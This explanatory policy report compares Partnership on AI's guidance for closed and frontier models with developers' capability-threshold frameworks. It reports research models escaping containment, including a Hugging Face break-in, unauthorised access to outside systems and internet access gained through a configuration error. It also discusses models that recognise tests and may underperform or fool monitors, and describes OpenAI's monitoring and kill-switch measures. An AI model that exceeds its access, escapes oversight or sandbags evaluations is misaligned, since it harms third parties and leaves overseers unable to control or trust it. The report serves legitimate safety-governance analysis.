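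The lack of external evaluation matters somewhat less, since red teaming on the closed list involves outsiders. But PAI promises external evaluators enough access, computing power and time, and makes no equivalent promise to red teamers on a closed project. METR's work at four companies showed that outsiders can evaluate unreleased models, and the rules for the assessments that OpenAI began in November cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

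### Models inside products

The second meaning of "closed" comes from Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a November 2024 blog post with advice for the EU's AI Office. In this sense, a closed model is one that a company builds into its products without releasing it. PAI thought this approach might become more common, as it had with recommender systems, which companies use to choose the posts or videos people see online without giving the public access to the models.

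The short list is much harder to defend for a model inside a popular product, which can affect millions of people. In the same post, PAI argued that research releases need fewer guardrails than large deployments that could affect millions. Yet the guidance lists eight guidelines for a frontier model in closed development and 13 for a frontier research release.

PAI could reply that the short list is temporary if "closed" is only a stage before release, as it was in 2023. A model would then start with eight guidelines and have 22 by the time it reached the API. But a model that stays inside a product may never reach the API, so the longer list may never apply to it.

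### Does less access mean less risk?

PAI designed its lists to grow with a model's availability, which assumes that a model is less dangerous when fewer people can use it.

Keeping a model inside the company largely prevents misuse by outsiders. A fraudster can't write phishing emails with a model that only employees can reach. The company also knows who its employees are, and a biased answer reaches a few thousand of them instead of the whole public. Others besides PAI have concentrated on release too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has long wanted mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models.

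The assumption is weaker for models that act on their own. They can do damage without anyone misusing them, and the amount of damage depends on what they can access as well as how many people use them. A model that a company's own staff use may have access to more than the version the company sells. At OpenAI, such models can access the internet and the company's source code, internal infrastructure and Slack messages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures.

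The same report gives OpenAI's three reasons for strict controls during research. The models haven't yet had their pre-release safety training and reviews. Researchers sometimes use them in larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes maths problem. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually. All three reasons apply most strongly before release, when PAI's list is shortest.

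Companies also tend to hold back the models that worry them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay fits PAI's advice to define when a model should not be released. But PAI's scheme can apply the fewest guidelines to the models a company trusts least, because a model that fails its review stays in the closed category, with eight guidelines, while one that passes moves on to 22.

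Developers recognised the problem before the incidents of 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest danger level, "irrespective of deployment plans".

### Models that got out in 2026

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Under PAI's scheme, it would have been a closed model throughout. It got out during a cybersecurity evaluation, which is the kind of testing PAI wants from closed providers. More testing makes a model's dangers easier to find, but each test of a model that can hack is also a chance for it to hack something real.

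Anthropic also had incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. They did so without breaking out, since someone had accidentally given them internet access.

OpenAI's response shows how much work a company may need to do before releasing a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

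OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which previously had not covered every run where models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at each token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. At that cost, some companies will probably skip monitoring unless asked to do it, so its absence from PAI's closed list is more serious.

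Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that on 20 September a research model took advantage of a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the model was working on a training task that involved searching, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed it by a wide margin.

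OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed both training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. So OpenAI had evidently also stopped its staff from using some models.

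The September incident is better evidence that containment can fail than that the failure will be disastrous, because asking a chatbot some questions is fairly harmless. The July break-in is stronger evidence, because it affected another company. Monitoring caught the problem in September, but PAI asks for monitoring only once a model has left closed development.

OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It can shorten only the delay after someone gives the order, and most of the delay in September probably came earlier.

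### Reviews before staff use

PAI puts research and internal deployment in one category. A model in a sealed test environment and a model that a thousand engineers use every day both count as closed, so the same eight guidelines apply to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out the company's new approach on 18 November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

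At OpenAI, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, the first review tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model tends to behave, and sets up filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as it does for the public. Once staff have the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

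PAI's risk-management guideline covers development in general terms, but the only decision it mentions specifically is whether to release the model. A provider could therefore follow the guideline and still give a new model to every employee without a review. A weakness of OpenAI's reviews is that the company conducts them itself, though a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process.

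PAI recommended safety cases before the companies did. Almost three years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a long-term aim. OpenAI's timing is more practical, because developers can test a partly trained model but not one that is only planned. In the meantime, PAI had left safety cases out of its closed checklist.

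PAI's closed list doesn't mention using internal models for research to make AI more capable, but Anthropic has addressed this use. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could speed up until people can no longer check it properly. Amodei wants legal "speed limits" to keep it from reaching that point. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

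Two weeks is longer than outside evaluators had with several earlier Claude models, so the wait could be useful if Anthropic spends it on testing, but it would do little about a problem that takes months to appear. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic also put off training its next model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the CEO's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

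## How do capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks work?

Several AI companies publish their own safety frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability. A company whose model reaches a threshold must have stated safeguards in place or halt.

A company starts by naming a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It works out what ability would let a model make that harm much more likely, and tests its models for that ability at set points, such as before a release. If a model has the ability, or if the company can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards it described in advance. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops developing or releasing the model until they are. Writing these rules early makes sense because a company will find it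 harder to be strict once the model is finished and customers are waiting for it.

### A biological weapons example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For example, a model would qualify if it could guide a biology graduate through the whole process and correct mistakes along the way, but not if it could only recite textbook facts about a virus.

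Anthropic assesses its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It has a similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, for models that only its staff use, but that rule covers sabotage and automated research, not weapons.

Suppose Anthropic has 30 science graduates do a planning exercise with the model's help and 30 others do it without. (These numbers are invented.) If the first group does far better, the model has probably reached the threshold. If it does only slightly better, 60 people may be too few to tell whether the model helped. Anthropic was similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

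Those safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users, such as some biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and has security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the new model to what it could do with the best models of 2023. The fixed date is useful because each new model would look like a small step if compared with the latest ones.

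At this level, Anthropic's plans fall short of its own advice to the industry. It promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and to share policy recommendations with governments. But it recommends that developers make their safeguards strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers. That would probably include security at about level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, a level meant to withstand most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.

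### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, five weeks before PAI released its guidance. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

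OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and keep developing one only if its risk was high or lower.

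Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause further development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols.

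A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the three that already had frameworks. They agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

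Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and started from specific outcomes, such as a catastrophic attack, rather than from general abilities. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to bring about such an outcome and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta would keep a model inside the company if it offered significant help but not enough to carry out the attack. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development harder to reach, since a model doesn't meet it if people could do the same with other tools.

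### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic began loosening the details of its framework well before it gave up its commitment to pause. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a requirement that its tests include a safety margin, so that they would give warning while a model was still well short of a danger level. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set such a margin precisely. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stronger security standard, it decided that the standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological risk came from large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model.

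After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic withdrew this commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others carry on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning is plausible, but if every leading company uses it at the same time, none of them has to stop.

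Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy has four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve current protections | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
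| Replacing scarce experts in creating new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded groups |
| Having enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that could lead to a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment and security, publish reviewed reports | Protect against leading states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

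Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has a model at the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained catastrophic risk, but its own protections are worse than theirs. Both require knowledge about other companies that Anthropic will rarely have. Neither promise applies if a few rivals are close behind and one of them is careless.

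Anthropic replaced the old commitment largely with reporting. In its Risk Reports, it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them.

An April 2026 revision made explicit that Anthropic can still pause when it chooses. In November, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still considers a halt to all AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The November pause shows that a company can hold back without having promised to, but customers and governments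 can't count on Anthropic to do so again because no rule required it.

### OpenAI's Critical model

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of the three areas the company tracks: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

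OpenAI also said it might relax these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company could now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its previous limit was medium risk. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

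On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Many training and evaluation jobs stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority in the move.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model at the Critical level in any area. The restrictions began 25 days before the confirmation, which is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does and that a company can act before it is certain. However, the Hugging Face break-in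 had happened only weeks earlier and probably explains some of the caution.

OpenAI also decided that the framework itself was no longer adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. OpenAI wanted the new version to combine its training and deployment safeguards and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and it does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. The 2025 thresholds therefore still seem to apply, with stricter practices added.

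### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest of the four to apply. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has become twice as fast as it was without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

Progress is twice as fast when one year brings two years' worth of it. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both the computing power they use and their efficiency in using it in one year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

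In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition so that the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is steady because other sources of progress are running out. The company wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. A day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential evidence.

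On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, which based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the filing is about the company's progress, while the earlier statement is about a single model.

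Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report leaves out important information. It is unclear whether that rule applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. Crossing the threshold also doesn't require Anthropic to stop, unless it is well ahead of its competitors or behind them on safety.

### Why thresholds are hard to apply

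A threshold describes what could happen in the real world, but a company can only test an approximation of it. For example, nobody can ethically check whether a student could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers instead use questions, simulated tasks and harmless substitutes, then judge how well the results predict the real danger.

A test can also underestimate a model if the testers don't bring out its full ability. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability. Another round of tests was three days late. These were small failures, and readers know about them only because Anthropic reported them.

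Developers have responded by relying less on fixed tests and more on written arguments that draw on several kinds of evidence. These arguments are more flexible than tests but easier to stretch beyond the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Publishing is sensible in a borderline case because the public gets the analysis even if the company's judgement is wrong.

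Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and might then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Besides citing good behaviour in tests, the company therefore argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that earlier models and models deliberately trained to misbehave give some idea of what to expect, and that monitoring would probably catch many problems.

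Some of these supporting arguments are weak by themselves. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training methods gave a model severe hidden faults across all situations, and reaches "very unlikely" by combining this with other evidence. This works if the pieces of evidence are independent, but several might fail together if a model could fool both the tests and the monitors.

Companies also judge their own risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether an assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve it. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Anthropic had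 Claude review the part on hidden faults. This review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is not an independent check on whether Claude can be trusted.

Outside review is the developers' most convincing reply, and METR's work shows its value and limits. METR saw private data and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold. But Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust METR because they can't check the evidence. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate.

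### A limit on general capability

Each threshold for weapons or hacking needs its own tests. In late November 2026, OpenAI suggested adding a limit based on a model's overall capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use a common measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

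The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Testers show the model text it was not trained on and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

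OpenAI published results for 13 models, measured on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. The faster decline makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that it has no close competitor, which is a condition of one of its remaining promises to delay.

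On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, with developers showing adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity would be one measure among several. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not say where the limit should be or how a company would pass. Like Anthropic, it argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI wants common rules to solve this problem, whereas Anthropic had responded to it in February by weakening its own promise.

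Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on common measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit. He said it misses much of what makes a model capable, because it does not measure the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Developers could easily manipulate it, and a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August over safety concerns.

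Some data support the objection about later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity after pretraining, scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect. Ivanov was unsure whether closed models do behave this way, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training.

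Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported a limit despite similar doubts. To show how easy manipulation could be, they described a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The three also thought that today's pretrained models might already be good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

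Their biggest reservation was that, while the limit held, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't yet using. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and quickly make up the lost progress. They therefore wanted to restrict this research too, and to have a third party judge whether companies were complying, a role Pachocki had not assigned to anyone.

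## Where does the guidance match capability thresholds, and where does it differ?

PAI published its guidance before most AI companies had a safety framework, but five weeks after Anthropic published its policy. PAI had already announced in July 2023 that its practices would vary with a model's capability, so it probably did not get that idea from Anthropic. Anthropic's policy introduced a link between specific dangerous capabilities and required safeguards, which PAI's guidance doesn't have.

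### Is there evidence of influence?

The many similarities between the two approaches are poor evidence that one shaped the other, because similar people were discussing the same problems in the same months. Citations and acknowledgements are better evidence.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, cites four sources for its general approach: a UK government paper on safety processes, a post by METR, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. It doesn't cite PAI, although Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, who contributed to that version, had been in PAI's working group. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits Barnhart and four others with developing the update.

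So at least one person worked on both texts and could have carried ideas from one to the other. But Google DeepMind listed the sources of its approach and did not include PAI, which suggests that any influence was small.

There is also little sign that companies' frameworks influenced PAI's guidance. Jared Mueller of Anthropic was in PAI's working group and presumably knew about his employer's policy, yet PAI adopted neither the policy's safety levels nor its commitment to pause. By November 2024, three companies had published frameworks. In that month's checklist for frontier models behind an API, PAI referred providers to the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group), Berkeley's draft risk profile and PAI's own library on data work, but not to any company's framework.

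PAI recommended safety cases in October 2023, Google DeepMind included them in May 2024, and Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that safety-case methods had inspired some of its changes. This overlap doesn't show that any of the three influenced the others, because engineers in fields such as nuclear power had been writing safety cases for decades and each organization could have borrowed the idea independently.

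### What they have in common

Both approaches call for more precautions as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's first framework divided these precautions more finely than PAI does. It had five levels of security, from ordinary measures such as multi-factor authentication to systems where people generally can't access the weights, and four separate levels of safeguards for models in use.

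PAI wants providers to forecast a frontier model's abilities before they develop it. Google DeepMind built its forecasts into its testing schedule. It planned "early warning evaluations" that a model should pass while still a full testing interval away from a threshold. If the forecast is right, the company has time to prepare before the model becomes dangerous. The interval was based partly on a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines model size, data, computing used and improvements in algorithms. That increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. PAI doesn't specify how much warning a provider should aim for.

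Both approaches include tests for dangerous capabilities, but not always for the same ones. PAI's only example in this guideline is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework also covered persuasion, but in April 2025 OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion either.

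PAI made outside evaluation a baseline practice in 2023, while Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve independent third parties in May 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has more detailed rules for outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see nearly everything in the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic has to arrange such a review only in limited cases, such as when its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, but PAI wants outsiders to test every frontier model offered through an API.

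The two approaches also use safety cases at different times. PAI recommends one before development. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind has prepared a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a threshold for misuse, and a corporate governance body has to approve it. DeepMind's use is stronger because the governance body can reject the safety case, and the case is about a finished model.

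PAI's other main precaution is a limited release before a full one. Developers often achieve something similar by requiring different safeguards for different groups of users. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, required intensive red teaming before releasing a model that needed its stronger safeguards to the general public. Anthropic could instead rely on access controls and monitoring when only its own staff and sufficiently trusted users had access.

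### The main differences

| Question | PAI's guidance | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to stricter treatment? | Mostly being ahead of other models | Mostly having a stated dangerous ability |
| When does the company decide? | When it fills in the form, and again after a significant update | After tests, at set intervals or before a release |
| What follows? | More planning, testing and reporting | Stated safeguards, or a delay until they are ready |
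| Does the type of release matter? | Yes, it changes the list of guidelines | Yes, but usually as one factor in choosing safeguards |
| Which harms count? | Sixteen risks, from bias to biological weapons | Severe or catastrophic harm |

The first row includes the word "mostly" because both approaches have exceptions. On its website, Partnership on AI asks whether someone could misuse a model for a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and the answer doesn't depend on what rival models can do. But a yes only puts the model in the Advanced category, which also includes ordinary chatbots.

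Developers also define some capability thresholds by comparison. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for helping amateurs with biological threats referred to amateurs' ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". If other means include rival chatbots, a model has to offer more each year to reach the threshold as those chatbots improve. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon avoids this by using the best models of 2023 as its baseline.

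Some of PAI's frontier practices start before research begins, so a provider has to predict whether its finished model will be ahead of the field. Even if it forecasts the model's abilities perfectly, it could still choose the wrong category because a competitor released something better in the meantime.

A company that uses a capability threshold can wait for test results before adding safeguards, but the results may come late. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra after several days of tests, the night before announcing it. The company responded quickly, but the model already existed, so the safeguards came too late for the earlier part of its development.

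Companies can also apply thresholds to models they don't yet have. Anthropic did this with its threshold for automated research. Zinner recounts that the company had earlier warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This approach is closer to PAI's, which starts with a forecast, and it has the same weakness, since outsiders can't easily check what a company expects.

### Practices or safeguards?

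Moving from PAI's Advanced category to its frontier category brings more planning and testing, but no tighter baseline controls on customers.

A threshold usually leads to more specific requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, describes what OpenAI must do when a model reaches its High level. It must apply security controls in all three areas. For biology and hacking, it also needs safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders. For hacking, it probably also needs protection against the model's own misbehaviour if staff use the model on a large scale.

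The commentary also points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level, the more dangerous of the two. Google DeepMind had a similar gap in 2024. Its strictest safeguards for deployed models were meant to give high confidence that nobody could use a dangerous capability, but the company described the technical means of doing this as "an open research problem".

Anthropic has moved somewhat towards PAI's approach. It used to list the controls it would need for future models, but now finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It also can't yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. So the two approaches differ most at the lower thresholds, where developers already have safeguards they can name. For the most dangerous models, both leave much to the company's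 judgement.

### Which harms count?

Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as harms such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". PAI has practices for problems well outside this definition, including a model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants, low wages for data workers, and the electricity that training uses.

Anthropic addresses harms short of catastrophe through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google DeepMind presents its framework as an addition to Google's existing safety practices. PAI puts into one document what a company may spread across several. But the companies' strictest rules, those that can delay a release, are tied to the capability thresholds. If a company discovers serious bias a week before launch, nothing in these frameworks calls for a delay. PAI does tell companies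 to adapt their plans to their test results, though it doesn't specify how bad a result has to be to warrant a change.

The narrower scope lets a company write an exact threshold for help with weapons and concentrate its best testers on that risk. The company would struggle to do the same for sixteen risks, some of which, such as bias, vary by country or use.

### How do current frameworks treat open weights?

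PAI treats publishing a model's weights as a type of release with its own list of guidelines, whereas developers' frameworks mostly treat weights as something to protect from theft. For example, Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, has a policy that covers the theft and unauthorised modification of weights but has no rules for publishing them.

According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the latest version, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

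A capability threshold implies a rule for open release even if none is stated. Since users can remove the safeguards, the developer should ignore them and test what the model could do if malicious users modified it. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework already counted abilities that a model could gain from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning". The developer can publish the model if it stays below every threshold after such changes. Otherwise, publication would give everyone the dangerous ability. OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way when it tested gpt-oss.

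Partnership on AI (PAI) suggested a similar test in its 2024 checklist for open models, but didn't say which result should prevent publication. A capability threshold does, so it gives developers a firmer answer about dangerous models. For other models, it doesn't help developers with the licence, the documentation or the labelling of synthetic images, all of which PAI covers.

### Two models, two sets of rules

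Two invented models show how much the choice of approach can matter. Suppose that two companies finish them in December 2026.

Alder is an ordinary chatbot with average scores, and its company offers no tools that let it act in the world. In a planning exercise, science graduates who use Alder get 60% of the steps towards a known biological weapon right, compared with 20% for graduates who use only a search engine. Two rival chatbots have given the same level of help for a year.

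On PAI's form, the company answers no to all four frontier questions and yes to the question about biological misuse, so Alder is an Advanced model. If the company offers Alder through an API, 19 guidelines apply, including filtering its answers and adapting the release to the test results. A careful company would take the results of the exercise seriously. But the same guidelines would apply if Alder knew nothing about biology, and PAI would not advise the company against publishing the weights.

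Under Anthropic's policy, Alder would almost certainly cross the lower threshold for weapons. The company would need classifiers and the other safeguards Anthropic uses at this level. OpenAI would probably rate Alder as High in biology and require safeguards before release. The rivals' head start wouldn't change either classification, though OpenAI could relax its requirements if the rivals had no comparable safeguards.

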